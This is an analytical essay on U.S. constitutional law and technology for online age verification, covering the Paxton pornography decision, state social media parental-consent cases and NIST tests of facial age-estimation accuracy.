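The challengers argued that *Reno* and the 2004 COPA ruling required strict scrutiny. Thomas replied that both cases concerned bans, because the statutes offered age checks only as a defense to a criminal charge. He called the defense in *Reno* "illusory" because of the technology of the time. Under COPA, prosecutors could still charge a publisher that had checked every visitor, and the publisher would have had to prove its defense at trial, whereas the Texas law requires the state to prove that the site failed to check.

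Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, called the difference "but a smidge," since the burden of proof decides a case only when the evidence is evenly balanced. This slightly understates the difference, because publishers could face prison under COPA, and a criminal trial is expensive and frightening even for a defendant who will win. These risks made COPA a heavier burden, but they did not make it a ban, since a publisher with a working age check could lawfully have shown adults the same material under COPA as under the Texas law.

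Thomas also devoted several pages to changes in technology. In 1999, only two in five American households had internet access, mostly through slow telephone lines. By 2024, 95% of teenagers had access to a smartphone. Pornhub, one of the sites involved in the case, published 1.36 million hours of new content in 2019.

He wrote that both old cases remained precedents, but he used these changes to read them narrowly. The justices of 1997 and 2004 had ruled on the internet they knew, he reasoned, and could not have meant to settle how states might regulate today's internet. Kagan agreed that technology had changed, but she thought the change mattered only to whether a law passes strict scrutiny. The 2004 ruling supports her, since the Court asked for newer evidence but kept strict scrutiny in place.

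### Applying intermediate scrutiny

Once Thomas had chosen the test, the Texas law met it easily. Protecting children from sexual material was an important interest, and the age check served it by making a ban on minors' access harder to evade. The permitted methods were also already in use for online gambling, alcohol sales and car rentals, and a judge had found in 1999 that tens of thousands of pornographic sites relied on a service that took copies of passports or driver's licenses.

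The challengers again proposed filters, an argument that had kept COPA blocked in 2004. They also suggested that internet providers could block adult content unless a household asked for it. Thomas was willing to assume that these alternatives would work as well as the age check or better, but that did not matter under intermediate scrutiny.

It also did not matter to the Court that children could find pornography through search engines and social networks. Thomas added that Texas could reasonably think that a site with a high proportion of sexual content is less suitable for children than a mostly harmless one.

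Thomas's answer on privacy was weaker. He wrote that websites and verification companies have "every incentive to assure users of their privacy," but a company with that incentive can still lose users' data. Smith had at least pointed to the act's penalties for retaining information, which New York's law in *Ginsberg* lacked. Thomas also observed that pornography has always carried a stigma, and that this had never exempted the industry from regulation.

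### Kagan's dissent

Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Kagan's dissent. All three accepted that minors have no right to this material and that Texas has a compelling interest in keeping it from them, but they disagreed with the majority about how strongly the Constitution protects adults' access to it.

Kagan thought strict scrutiny clearly applied because the law makes it harder for adults to see speech they have a right to see, and does so because of what the speech depicts. She cited four earlier cases in which the Court had applied strict scrutiny to laws that restricted adults' access to sexual material to protect children: *Reno*, the COPA ruling, *Playboy*, and a 1989 case about recorded sexual phone messages. Thomas described all four as cases about bans. Kagan replied that the law in *Playboy* had left the channels on the air for eight hours a night, and that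 the Court had expressly called it a burden.

She also considered this burden heavier than showing ID at the door of a club. The visitor gives a website information linked to their taste in pornography, and the operator might sell it, lose it to hackers or have to surrender it to a court. Ezra had found that the checks would cost a site at least $40,000 per 100,000 visitors, or 40 cents each, near the bottom of the range verification services charged at the time of the COPA trial. Texas boasted that the expense had driven one major operator out of the state.

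Kagan rejected the comparison with *O'Brien*. The ban in that case applied to anyone who destroyed a draft card, whether or not they meant to convey a message. She compared it to a rule against camping in certain parks that happened to prevent a protest about homelessness. The Texas law, by contrast, applies only to speech. She wrote that if a state required identification to visit websites about the Supreme Court, judges would apply strict scrutiny, just as they would to a ban.

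Even so, she thought the Texas law might survive. A court should expect any law that effectively keeps children away from online pornography to affect some adults. Texas might be able to show that filters protect children much less well than age checks do. The court would then set filters aside and ask only whether another kind of age check would work equally well and burden adults less. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned similarly when he voted to uphold COPA in 2004.

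Kagan's test would have forced Texas to answer whether a covered site must check visitors' ages for all its pages or only the explicit ones, and whether it may use a face scan, which the challengers considered less of a threat to privacy. The majority left both questions open. Texas said the law allowed face scans, but the challengers read it differently. Thomas thought the law survived this challenge either way. Kagan objected that an adult might therefore have to show a government ID to read a page suitable for children, because a third of the site's content was obscene for two-year-olds.

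### Whether "incidental" assumes its own result

Kagan called the majority's reasoning circular. In her view, Thomas had defined adults' right so that it already included the age check, then found that the check did not directly burden that right. Thomas replied that Kagan's own reasoning was circular because she had assumed that the age check infringes a right before asking whether the state's power over minors includes the power to require the check.

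The parent's affidavit suggests that Kagan is right. If adults had no right at all to avoid age verification, Texas could demand the affidavit, since it too verifies age. Thomas thought Texas could not, so adults must have a right to avoid at least some age checks. A coherent defense of Thomas is that adults have no right to avoid a *reasonable* check, and that courts can use intermediate scrutiny to reject unreasonable ones. But this doesn't explain why courts should apply the more lenient test when the law singles out speech by its content.

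A state's power to enforce a law also does not entitle it to use every means of enforcement. For example, a state may punish defamation. If it required newspapers to send every article about a named person to a licensed fact-checker before publication, it could say that it was only enforcing its libel law and that the delay to accurate articles was incidental. A court would almost certainly reject this argument, because advance review is not an ordinary way to enforce libel law. Thomas's argument is stronger because shops ordinarily ask for proof of age before selling a sexual magazine. It therefore depends much more on that history than on his description of the burden on adults as incidental.

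That history gives Thomas some support, but less than he suggested. No adult customer in *Ginsberg* had objected to showing identification, and Thomas acknowledged that the 1968 decision did not squarely address the burden on adults. He also relied on the fact that nobody seemed to have challenged the shops' age checks since. Adults may not have sued because everyone accepts the checks as legitimate, or because they don't mind showing a card to a clerk who will soon forget it. If the second explanation is right, a judge can infer little from the lack of lawsuits about the burden of uploading a driver's license to a pornographic website.

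Thomas had a better point, which was that Ginsberg himself was an adult. New York restricted what he could sell because of its content, yet the justices applied only rational-basis review, so a content-based restriction on an adult does not always trigger strict scrutiny. Kagan did not really answer this. She could have answered that New York punished a sale to a boy who had no right to the magazine, whereas the Texas law also burdens adults who have a right to see the material.

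Using the label largely assumes the result. Thomas could have said more directly that age checks for this material are an old and accepted practice, and that judges should therefore apply intermediate scrutiny. That rule would have been narrower, and much of the later dispute over the decision's reach is about whether he adopted a broader one.

### How far the decision reaches

On the narrow reading, the decision covers only material that minors have no right to see. EFF, a digital rights group that had opposed the Texas law, supports this reading with three passages from Thomas's opinion. Thomas described the state's power as one "to prevent minors from accessing speech that is obscene from their perspective." He called the burden on adults incidental to regulating "activity that is not protected by the First Amendment," and wrote that strict scrutiny remains "the standard for reviewing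 the direct targeting of fully protected speech." Clay Calvert (2025) adds in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton Is Narrow* that the case was rare because the same material was lawful for adults to view and unlawful for minors. Most of what teenagers read and post on social media is lawful for both adults and minors.

The best evidence for the narrow reading may be a footnote in which Thomas agreed with Kagan that, for fully protected speech, the level of scrutiny is the same whether a law bans the speech or only burdens it. The distinction matters only for speech that the First Amendment "partially protects." If a state required an age check for news or video games, it could not argue for lower scrutiny on the ground that adults would eventually get in.

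On the broad reading, the justices approved age checks as a general regulatory tool. Calvert reports that Jason Anavitarte, the majority leader of Georgia's state senate, took this view and said a federal judge now had "no choice" but to let the state's social media law take effect. Some of Thomas's sentences sound general when read alone. "Requiring age verification is common when a law draws lines based on age," he wrote, adding that "fundamental rights that turn on age are no different." His statement that adults have no right to avoid age verification does not mention sexual material either. Thomas also wrote that the statute "does not ban adults from accessing this material" but only requires them to verify their age first, and EFF concedes that this sentence lacks an express limit. *Supreme Court Traps Itself in Muddy First Amendment Standards*, a commentary for Bloomberg Law, favors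 the narrow reading but calls the majority's language "less than clear."

The narrow reading fits the Court's reasoning better. In each of Thomas's examples, the age check enforced a limit the state could already set. Texas may ask for proof of age from people registering to vote because it may refuse to register a 15-year-old. But it generally may not forbid a 15-year-old to read about an election, so an age check on election news would have no valid limit to enforce. A state that relies on the broad reading must first show that it may keep minors away from the speech in question.

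The *Harvard Law Review* comment goes further and argues that the decision's reasoning can extend to almost no other speech, because sexual material is the only kind protected for adults but not for minors. It compares the decision to one from the 1970s that let Detroit apply special zoning rules to adult theaters, on the theory that the city was concerned about crime nearby and not about the films. Scholars feared that this theory would "eviscerate" the rules on content-based laws, but the justices have so far confined it to sexual material.

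The decision's reasoning could also extend to laws that have nothing to do with age. Thomas compared the Texas law to prohibitions of defamation, fraud and incitement, which are unprotected regardless of audience. The Congressional Research Service explains that, on an expansive reading, a court might apply intermediate scrutiny to any law aimed at unprotected speech, even if the law is content-based and burdens protected speech. For example, a state might require everyone who posts investment advice online to verify their identity, in order to deter fraud. The state would cite *Paxton* and argue that the burden on honest advisers is incidental. The advisers would reply that their speech is fully protected and that there is no long tradition of identity checks for people who give their opinion of a stock. The court would also have to decide whether the law was really aimed at fraud, and the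 Congressional Research Service notes that the justices left unclear what evidence should settle that.

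## Age checks for lawful speech on social media and in app stores

Most of what a 15-year-old reads, watches or posts online is lawful for people of any age, so a state restricting it can't argue, as Texas did about pornography, that minors have no right to it. At least a dozen states have still limited minors' access to social media since 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now*. Many of these laws require platforms to identify minors and refuse them an account unless a parent consents. Texas has imposed a similar requirement on app stores.

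NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Snap, has challenged many of the laws. Judges have disagreed even about very similar statutes, and much of the disagreement is over how to read a 2011 Supreme Court decision about video games.

### Minors' speech rights after *Brown*

The California law in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) banned shops from selling or renting violent video games to minors, though an adult could still buy one for a child. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, started from the rule that minors have "a significant measure of First Amendment protection." He wrote that a state may protect children from harm but has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed."

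California wanted to restrict children's access to violent games, as *Ginsberg* had allowed states to restrict their access to sexual material. Scalia called creating a new category of speech restricted only for children "unprecedented and mistaken." The games were therefore fully protected speech, and the law had to pass strict scrutiny.

California then had to identify "an actual problem in need of solving" and show that restricting speech was "actually necessary to the solution." It conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. The studies it cited found at best a correlation between playing violent games and very small effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes afterward. Other violent media had much the same effects. The state bore the burden of proof, so Scalia would not accept ambiguous evidence.

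California also argued that the law helped parents. Scalia answered that some of the children barred from buying games had parents who didn't mind, so the law enforced "what the State thinks parents ought to want." He also objected that the law let any parent, aunt or uncle give a child games that California called dangerous, without requiring anyone to verify the relationship. Any parental-consent law is open to both objections, because it restricts children whose parents see no problem and lets other children reach the supposedly dangerous material once an adult agrees.

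Justice Clarence Thomas dissented alone on this point. He argued that the freedom of speech, as the founding generation understood it, did not include a right to speak to minors without going through their parents. If a majority adopted his view, nearly every parental-consent law would be constitutional.

### Laws that failed strict scrutiny

In 2023 Arkansas passed one of the earliest of the new laws, which required large social media companies to verify the age of new account holders and to get a parent's consent for minors. Judge Timothy Brooks struck it down in March 2025 in *NetChoice v. Griffin*. He accepted that "unfettered social media access can and does harm minors," but he objected to the state's remedy. NetChoice's *Motion to Stay Issuance of Mandate* (2026), filed in the Ohio case, quotes his explanation that Arkansas had put barriers around whole platforms "rather than placing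 those barriers around the content or functions that raise concern."

Virginia's S.B. 854 was milder. It let children under 16 keep their accounts but limited them to one hour a day on each platform unless a parent changed the setting. A teenager under 16 who had watched an hour-long political debate on YouTube would have needed a parent's permission to watch a reply to it that day. Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law on February 27, 2026, in *NetChoice v. Jones*. She wrote that a state generally has no authority to block minors' access to protected speech, and that the test was "whether there are less restrictive alternatives," not whether the limit would be effective.

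Federal judges in Georgia and Louisiana also applied strict scrutiny in 2025 and blocked their states' restrictions. The Georgia ruling described the parental-consent requirement as a potentially "insurmountable" barrier for some young speakers, since a teenager whose parents refuse or never respond has no other way to gain access.

Ohio's law also lost in the trial court, where Judge Algenon Marbley struck it down in April 2025 and called it a "breathtakingly blunt instrument." He compared it to requiring children to have a permission slip to enter a library because they might wander into the adult section. An appeals court reversed him fourteen months later.

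### How Ohio's law survived

Ohio's H.B. 33 requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account on a website where users have profiles, make connections and post material for each other. The law covers sites that target children or that children can reasonably be expected to use. An operator that violated the law for 100 days could owe up to $310,000.

Ohio's statute doesn't mention age verification. At a hearing, the state's lawyer called it "a self-reporting statute" and said that platforms would not have to check whether a child had lied about being over 16. ACLU of Ohio's *Netchoice, LLC v. Yost (amicus)* argued that the law burdens adults to the extent that they must demonstrate their age. On the state's reading, adults may never have to do so, and a decision upholding the law would not necessarily be precedent for upholding one that makes everyone upload a license.

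The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, ruled for Ohio in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* on June 18, 2026. Judges Eric Clay, Alice Batchelder and Kevin Ritz each wrote an opinion. Clay and Ritz agreed that the law was content-based and had to pass strict scrutiny, but Ritz thought it failed. Batchelder voted with Clay for a different reason, so Clay was the only judge to hold that the law survives strict scrutiny.

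Clay found the law content-based for two reasons. Officials may consider a site's subject matter, its music and whether it features celebrities who appeal to children when deciding whether the site should expect child users. The law also exempts sites where users interact only in comments on stories from an "established and widely recognized" news outlet, which favors news over other subjects.

Clay then distinguished *Brown*, reasoning that California had restricted particular ideas, whereas Ohio was addressing the effects of *using* social media, such as lost sleep, compulsive use and contact with predators, regardless of what a child reads there. In his view, the harm came largely from children using the platforms unsupervised, under contracts they did not understand, so involving a parent would reduce it even if the parent consented. He considered the consent requirement a "marginal burden"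 that "precisely targets" the problem. He added that he was not endorsing consent rules for information about American history or medical services.

This distinction has some merit. A video game sold in a shop doesn't send notifications late at night, and the justices in *Brown* had evidence that games affected children much as other violent media did. But Ohio's law also applies to sites that have none of the features that worried Clay. He answered that NetChoice had not identified a member whose site lacks them. Yet earlier in the same opinion, he had quoted the co-owner of Dreamwidth, a blogging site and NetChoice member, as saying that the site does not use an algorithm to sort what users see.

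Clay also wondered whether a site without such features would be engaged in protected speech. That doubt is plausible if one counts only the site's own choices about what to show. But Dreamwidth's users are speaking too. Clay and Batchelder had both held that NetChoice could not assert the rights of minors who use its members' sites, and excluding the users' rights made the burden look smaller than it was.

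### The evidence of harm in *Yost*

Ohio relied heavily on a 2023 advisory from the U.S. Surgeon General. Batchelder described the main studies in it:

| Study | People studied | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort followed over time, adjusted for earlier mental health | 6,595 adolescents aged 12–15 | More than three hours a day on social media went with double the risk of poor mental health |
| Survey-based study | 10,904 14-year-olds | Greater use predicted poor sleep, poor body image and more depressive symptoms, especially in girls |
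| Facebook's staggered arrival at different colleges | College-aged people (359,827 observations) | Depression rose 9% and anxiety 12% over baseline |
| Randomized trial of leaving a platform for four weeks | Young adults and adults | Well-being improved by about 25–40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as therapy |

This is much better evidence than California had in 2011. But the two studies that best support a causal claim, the college study and the randomized trial, looked at people mostly too old for Ohio's law to cover. The studies of younger adolescents are observational, so their results may instead reflect unhappy teenagers spending more time online. The advisory itself states that most research was correlational and had produced "a range of results." Another study that Ohio submitted reported that some reviews had found only small or negligible links.

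In *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, Calvert (2026) criticizes Clay for not requiring the direct causal link that *Brown* demanded. Clay instead accepted a "potentially significant connection" and thought it enough that the link between social media and harm was "neither novel nor implausible." Calvert is right that this is a weaker standard. Clay also noted that NetChoice had offered no evidence that other media harm minors in the same way, but under strict scrutiny the state has to prove its case.

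Clay also argued that attacks on Ohio's evidence showed at most a factual dispute, and that a court should not grant summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, when important facts are in dispute. That would have been a good reason to send the case back for a trial, but the panel ordered the lower court to enter judgment for Ohio. The parties had agreed to forgo discovery and expert testimony, so no expert had faced questions about any of these studies.

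Ritz's dissent centered on the argument that even solid proof that social media harms children would not show that Ohio's remedy works. Once a parent consents, the law never requires them to look at the account again, so the child can use the site unsupervised for years. A parent can consent by calling a toll-free number, and Ritz asked how the person answering would know that the caller was the parent. He concluded that the law was too weak to prevent depression or compulsive use, yet still kept other children off harmless sites.

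Virginia's one-hour limit fits this research better than Ohio's consent requirement, because the cohort study links the higher risk to hours of use. The limit still failed strict scrutiny, which suggests that states usually find the test hard to pass.

Ohio's treatment of alternatives was also thin. NetChoice proposed that the state tell parents about the controls that devices and platforms already offer. Clay replied that children have many ways to get online, often anonymously, and that parents can't keep up with new platforms. Justice Stephen Breyer made a similar point about absent parents in 2004, but it did not save COPA. Clay accepted Ohio's explanation without comparing the two approaches. Calvert's view that Clay "gave short shrift" to parental controls seems right.

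Batchelder doubted that strict scrutiny applied to H.B. 33 and did not decide whether the law would pass it. She saw the statute as a consumer-protection law, aimed partly at terms of service that give platforms broad rights over children's posts and limit children's ability to sue. In her view, NetChoice challenged the whole statute without showing its full scope. A platform makes editorial choices when it selects posts for a feed but may not when it only carries private messages, and the record didn't allow her to compare the two. A state could make little use of her opinion in a case with a fuller record.

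Andy Wilson, who has since succeeded Dave Yost as attorney general, read the ruling more broadly. In the Ohio Attorney General's *Statement From AG Wilson on Ruling in Social Media Parental-Consent Case* (2026), he said the court had agreed that parents should get a say in what their children see online. That describes Clay's opinion well, but Batchelder did not decide that question.

### The Texas app store law

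Other courts have upheld age rules, at least provisionally, by choosing a more lenient test. The Texas App Store Accountability Act applies to app stores instead of platforms. It requires stores to verify users' ages, show parents an app's age rating, and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys something inside it. The law covers newspaper and dictionary apps as well as TikTok.

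Judge Robert Pitman blocked the act in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. He compared it to a law requiring every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before a teenager could enter, and again before the teenager could buy a book. He applied strict scrutiny, partly because the act exempts from parental consent apps for emergency services and apps run by or with certain nonprofits that administer standardized tests for college.

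On June 4, 2026, the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce the act during the appeal. Its order in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026) is preliminary, since the judges asked only whether Texas was likely to win. Only Judges Andrew Oldham and Jerry Smith endorsed the order's reasoning, while Judge Catharina Haynes agreed only with the result. Smith wrote the 2024 ruling on the Texas pornography law.

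The judges reasoned that an app listing is at most *commercial speech*, which is speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. Courts review most restrictions on commercial speech under a form of intermediate scrutiny, which requires a "reasonable fit" between the restriction and its aim. The judges included free apps because users give their data in exchange for them, and a child who downloads one may agree to location tracking and give up the right to sue. Under that test, they quickly found that age checks, ratings and parental consent were likely to advance the state's interest in children's safety and privacy.

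The commercial-speech argument works for an app's listing, but the act mainly affects downloads. Selling a work does not make it commercial speech. In *Brown*, California regulated only sales and rentals, and the justices still applied strict scrutiny. The order does not mention *Brown*. It relies instead on a 1989 case in which a company selling housewares gave talks on home economics at its sales parties, and the Court held that the talks did not turn a sales pitch into educational speech. But those talks accompanied the sale of housewares, while the product sold in an app store may itself be speech, such as a newspaper.

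The judges worried that without their rule, any company could trigger strict scrutiny by including some speech in a sale. A better argument is that the act is content-neutral because it covers nearly every app, while California singled out violence. The order points toward this argument by calling the act's provisions "content-neutral commercial regulations." But even intermediate scrutiny requires a court to weigh the burden on speech. The Fifth Circuit called the burden on stores and developers minimal. It did not discuss the burden on adults who must prove their age to download a Bible app or a bus timetable, or on the two minors among the plaintiffs.

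The judges' reasoning also didn't depend on the broad reading of the 2025 pornography decision. They cited that decision mainly for how intermediate scrutiny works, and the commercial-speech theory would apply just as well to a store that sold nothing unsuitable for children.

### Florida and California

Florida's H.B. 3 bars children under 14 from holding accounts on certain platforms and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. The law identifies the platforms by how much time children spend on them and by features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and feeds based on users' data, and it does not refer to subject matter. In November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, applied intermediate scrutiny and suspended an injunction against the law. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, who would have applied strict scrutiny, dissented and wrote that online, the law "effectively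 prohibits many minors from speaking at all."

California has focused more narrowly on what platforms do with children's data and attention. Its S.B. 976 restricts personalized feeds for minors unless a parent consents, and from 2027 it requires platforms to determine who is a minor. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit left most of the law in force. It considered the challenge to the age-assurance rules premature because the state had not yet written the regulations. But it blocked a requirement that platforms hide like counts from minors by default, which it considered a content-based restriction. Regulating a design feature can therefore restrict speech if the feature conveys information.

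Under the Age-Appropriate Design Code, an earlier California statute, online businesses that children are likely to use must either estimate users' ages or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children. A business that chooses the second option doesn't have to ask anyone for an ID. When the Ninth Circuit returned to the code in March 2026, it objected to an analysis that focused on social media companies "without considering any other potential applications," as Ritz noted in the Ohio case. That objection concerned the scope of the challenge, not whether age estimation is constitutional.

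### Why similar laws get different results

Exemptions explain part of the split. Legislators usually add them to spare sites that seem harmless or valuable, but a judge who sees that a law favors news or college tests may apply strict scrutiny to the whole law. The Fifth Circuit avoided strict scrutiny on this basis by reading the exemption for emergency apps as a rule about why people need a service, and the one for test providers as a rule about who is speaking. It added that a court could delete the test exemption. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2020, when it found that a ban on automated calls unlawfully favored calls to collect government debts, and removed that exception while keeping the ban.

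This gives legislatures an odd incentive to drop exemptions, because doing so restricts more speech but may subject the law to an easier test. Ohio could not escape strict scrutiny by deleting only its news exemption, because officials would still look at a site's subject matter and music to decide whether it appeals to children.

Courts also disagree about whether a rule that applies to contracts is a rule about speech. Ohio and Texas both pointed to terms of service that children can't understand. Clay refused to apply a less demanding test for that reason, since a law about contracts can still restrict who hears a speaker. He did consider the contracts when he asked whether Ohio's law was well tailored, and suggested that a platform could avoid penalties by not requiring one. That would be difficult for a site that needs its users' permission to display their posts. The Fifth Circuit based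 its choice of test on the transaction. Its approach could cover nearly every website, including newspapers and encyclopedias, because nearly all of them have terms of service. Ritz pointed out that Ohio could have taken the narrower step of banning the particular terms it objected to.

Rules about design features are probably a state's most promising option, and Brooks's ruling in Arkansas points toward them. A limit on overnight notifications would leave a teenager free to read anything on the platform. Feeds are harder to regulate because the Supreme Court said in 2024 that a platform can engage in expression when it chooses which posts to show and how. Clay observed that the tools platforms use to make these choices are among the features that seem to harm children, so a law against a harmful feature may also restrict an editorial choice.

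The way a state proved harm has mattered less than one might expect. Brooks and Clay accepted much the same claim that social media harms minors, but Brooks struck down the Arkansas law and Clay upheld Ohio's. They differed over how closely the remedy had to match the harm. The Fifth Circuit required even less of the state, and relied partly on a brief from advocacy groups to describe the dangers children face in app stores.

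### The pending appeals

NetChoice's motion lists where the other social media cases stood on August 11, 2026:

| State | Latest ruling on whether the state could enforce the law | Status of the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Struck down, March 2025 | Pending in the Eighth Circuit |
| Florida | Injunction suspended, November 2025 | Argued in the Eleventh Circuit, March 2026 |
| Georgia | Blocked, 2025 | Argued in the Eleventh Circuit, March 2026 |
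| Louisiana | Blocked, December 2025 | Fully briefed in the Fifth Circuit, June 2026 |
| Mississippi | Injunction suspended, July 2025 | Argued in the Fifth Circuit, February 2026 |
| Nebraska | Blocked, June 2026 | Pending in the Eighth Circuit |
| Utah | Blocked, 2024 | Argued in the Tenth Circuit, November 2025 |
| Virginia | Blocked, February 2026 | Fully briefed in the Fourth Circuit, June 2026 |

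The Ohio case may reach the Supreme Court before many of these appeals end. The Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case in early August, according to MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026). NetChoice then asked the panel to keep the ruling from taking effect, arguing that hundreds of thousands of Ohio minors could otherwise lose access to the sites overnight. It also cited Justice Brett Kavanaugh's remark, in an interim order, that Mississippi's similar law was "likely unconstitutional."

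The Sixth Circuit's order in *NetChoice, LLC v. David Anthony Yost* (2026) granted the request on August 17. Ohio cannot enforce H.B. 33 until the Supreme Court disposes of the case, unless NetChoice misses the deadline for its petition. That deadline is usually 90 days after an appeals court refuses a rehearing, which would have been November 3, but a justice can extend it by up to 60 days. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reported on October 23 that NetChoice had previewed its arguments in a filing that week, and described the petition as "upcoming."

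## How well age checks work

At the trial over the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) in 2006, Judge Lowell Reed found no product that could reliably establish a web user's age. Websites can now choose from dozens of age-check products. Some read an identity document, while others estimate age from a face or from account activity. Phones and app stores can also pass a user's age to the apps they run. These methods differ in accuracy and in how much they reveal about the user.

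### Documents and records

For a document check, the user photographs a driver's license or passport and then takes a selfie. Software reads the birth date, looks for signs of forgery, and compares the selfie with the photo on the document, which makes it harder for a teenager to use a parent's license. The website usually hires a specialist company to run the check and receives only a yes or no. The company still handles the user's name, birth date, document number and face, and may know which website requested the check.

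In a record check, the user enters some details, such as a name and phone number, and the verification company looks for a matching adult in the records of a bank, phone network or data broker. The check needs no photographs, but it can create a new record linking the person to the website. As with the services Reed examined, a match doesn't show that the user is the adult in the records.

*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) lists the age checks that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, considers capable of being highly effective. They include document checks with a face match, several kinds of record check, and facial age estimation. Ofcom does not accept a visitor's own statement of age.

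### Facial age estimation

Facial age estimation starts with a picture from the user's camera. Software finds the face and checks that it belongs to a live person, not a printed photo or a replayed video. A neural network trained on faces of known age then estimates the user's age, for example as 23.6, and the website applies its rules to that estimate to decide whether to grant access.

Because age estimates are inexact, websites usually set a *challenge age* above the legal limit, much as some bars ask for ID from anyone who looks under 30. If the legal limit is 18, the challenge age is often 25, and anyone whose estimated age is below 25 has to pass another check, usually of a document or a record.

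Facial age estimation can reveal less about a person than a document check. It uses one picture and does not require identifying the person, so the company can delete the picture as soon as it has an age estimate. A document check uses face recognition, which compares two pictures to determine whether they show the same person.

### Predictions from behavior

A platform can also estimate age from information it already has. OpenAI began doing this on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to the company's announcement, its system uses the age a user has stated, how long the account has existed, the times of day they are active, and how they use the service over time. Users classified as minors get a more restricted version of ChatGPT. An adult misclassified as a minor can correct the error by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company. The announcement included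 no error rates.

Most adults never notice such a system, which is its main attraction. But the platform must keep analyzing everyone's activity, and it holds both the prediction and the data behind it. The system also needs some history of a user's activity, so it is of little use to a website whose visitors have no account and stay for only ten minutes.

### Signals from a device or app store

With a device signal, someone establishes the user's age once. The operating system or app store then passes it to each app, usually as a range such as 13 to 15. Apple or Google might hold the birth date, while a game or chatbot app receives only the range.

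The age signal that apps receive can't be more accurate than the original check. The Texas app store law requires stores to verify age. California's A.B. 1043, as signed in 2025, instead relies on the age that the account holder enters when setting up the device. If a parent enters the wrong year, or lends a child their own phone, every app receives the same wrong age.

Phones can also carry a digital ID that confirms the holder is over 18 without showing a name or address. *Digital wallets challenge age check market to change* (Burt, 2026) describes verification companies moving toward systems that combine these IDs with age estimation.

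### The NIST tests

The best public measurements concern facial age estimation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a U.S. government agency, tests companies' software on about eleven million photographs of people whose ages are on record. The photographs come from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices, and NIST holds them on its own servers. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) contains the first results of the current test, and its August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms.

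The usual measure is *mean absolute error*, the average gap between people's estimated and actual ages. For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration office photographs, it ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years. On a set of visa photographs that NIST had also used in 2014, the lowest error fell from 4.3 years to 3.1 over a decade.

NIST also measures how often software estimates a minor's age to be at or above the challenge age, because an average error doesn't show how many minors would get through. With a challenge age of 25, the best algorithm let through 1.9% of 17-year-olds and the worst let through 52%. For 14-year-olds, the range was 0.1% to about 25%. A law that requires only "age estimation" could therefore result in anything from a fairly strict check to a nearly useless one.

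Errors also vary between groups. Most algorithms let 17-year-old girls through more often than boys of the same age. One algorithm from Yoti, a British company, let through 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia and 0.6% of 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. Another company's algorithm let through 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa. An algorithm that estimates higher ages for a group lets in more of that group's minors but asks fewer of its young adults for ID.

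These gaps are narrowing among newer algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, which covers results from May 2026. NIST updated the results again in July. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, notes that the rankings depend on which ages, groups and image quality matter to the buyer, so there is no single best product for a statute to require.

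The test conditions are easier than those in a teenager's bedroom. Immigration officers took the office photographs against a plain background and had people remove their glasses. The same Yoti algorithm's average error for young adults rose from 3.3 years on those photographs to 4.3 years on webcam pictures from the border. The test also leaves out deliberate attempts to fool the software.

Age-estimation software can be wrong even when the photos are good. NIST bought nearly 2,000 self-portraits from the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself in the same pose almost every day since 2000. The six algorithms in NIST's first round of testing typically overestimated his age by about five years, and their estimates fluctuated from one day's photo to the next.

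Age estimates improve when the algorithm can also use an earlier photo of the same person, taken at a known age. In slides on the project, NIST reported that such a photo cut one algorithm's average error from 3.02 to 1.99 years. But someone would have to keep the earlier photo, and the method would lose much of its privacy advantage.

### How the challenge age changes the result

Suppose 100,000 people visit a website for adults in a month, 10,000 of them aged 13 to 17, and the site uses the Yoti algorithm described above. Hanaoka and colleagues published average error rates for several challenge ages. Their average for minors gives less weight to younger children, who are less likely to try to get in, while their average for adults weights every age from 18 to 71 equally. Applying those rates to this site gives the following numbers.

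| Challenge age | Minors who pass, out of 10,000 | Adults sent to another check, out of 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 480 (4.8%) | 4,770 (5.3%) |
| 25 | 160 (1.6%) | 8,280 (9.2%) |
| 28 | 40 (0.4%) | 13,680 (15.2%) |
| 31 | 10 (0.1%) | 19,440 (21.6%) |

Raising the challenge age from 22 to 25 stops another 320 minors and 3,510 adults, or about 11 adults for each minor. Raising it from 28 to 31 stops another 30 minors and 5,760 adults, or 192 adults for each minor. The figures for minors are rough, since NIST's margin of error at a challenge age of 25 ranges from 80 to 240 minors.

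More accurate software would spare these adults only if the site also lowered its challenge age. With a challenge age of 25, a perfect estimator would still stop everyone aged 18 to 24, about 11,700 people or 13% of the adults in this example. Yoti's algorithm stops fewer because it wrongly estimates that some young adults are older than 25, and the same kind of mistake lets minors in.

The youngest adults would face most of the second checks. With a challenge age of 25, the algorithm would stop about 91% of 18-year-olds and 76% of 20-year-olds. A site popular with students would send a far larger share of its adult users to a second check than the table indicates.

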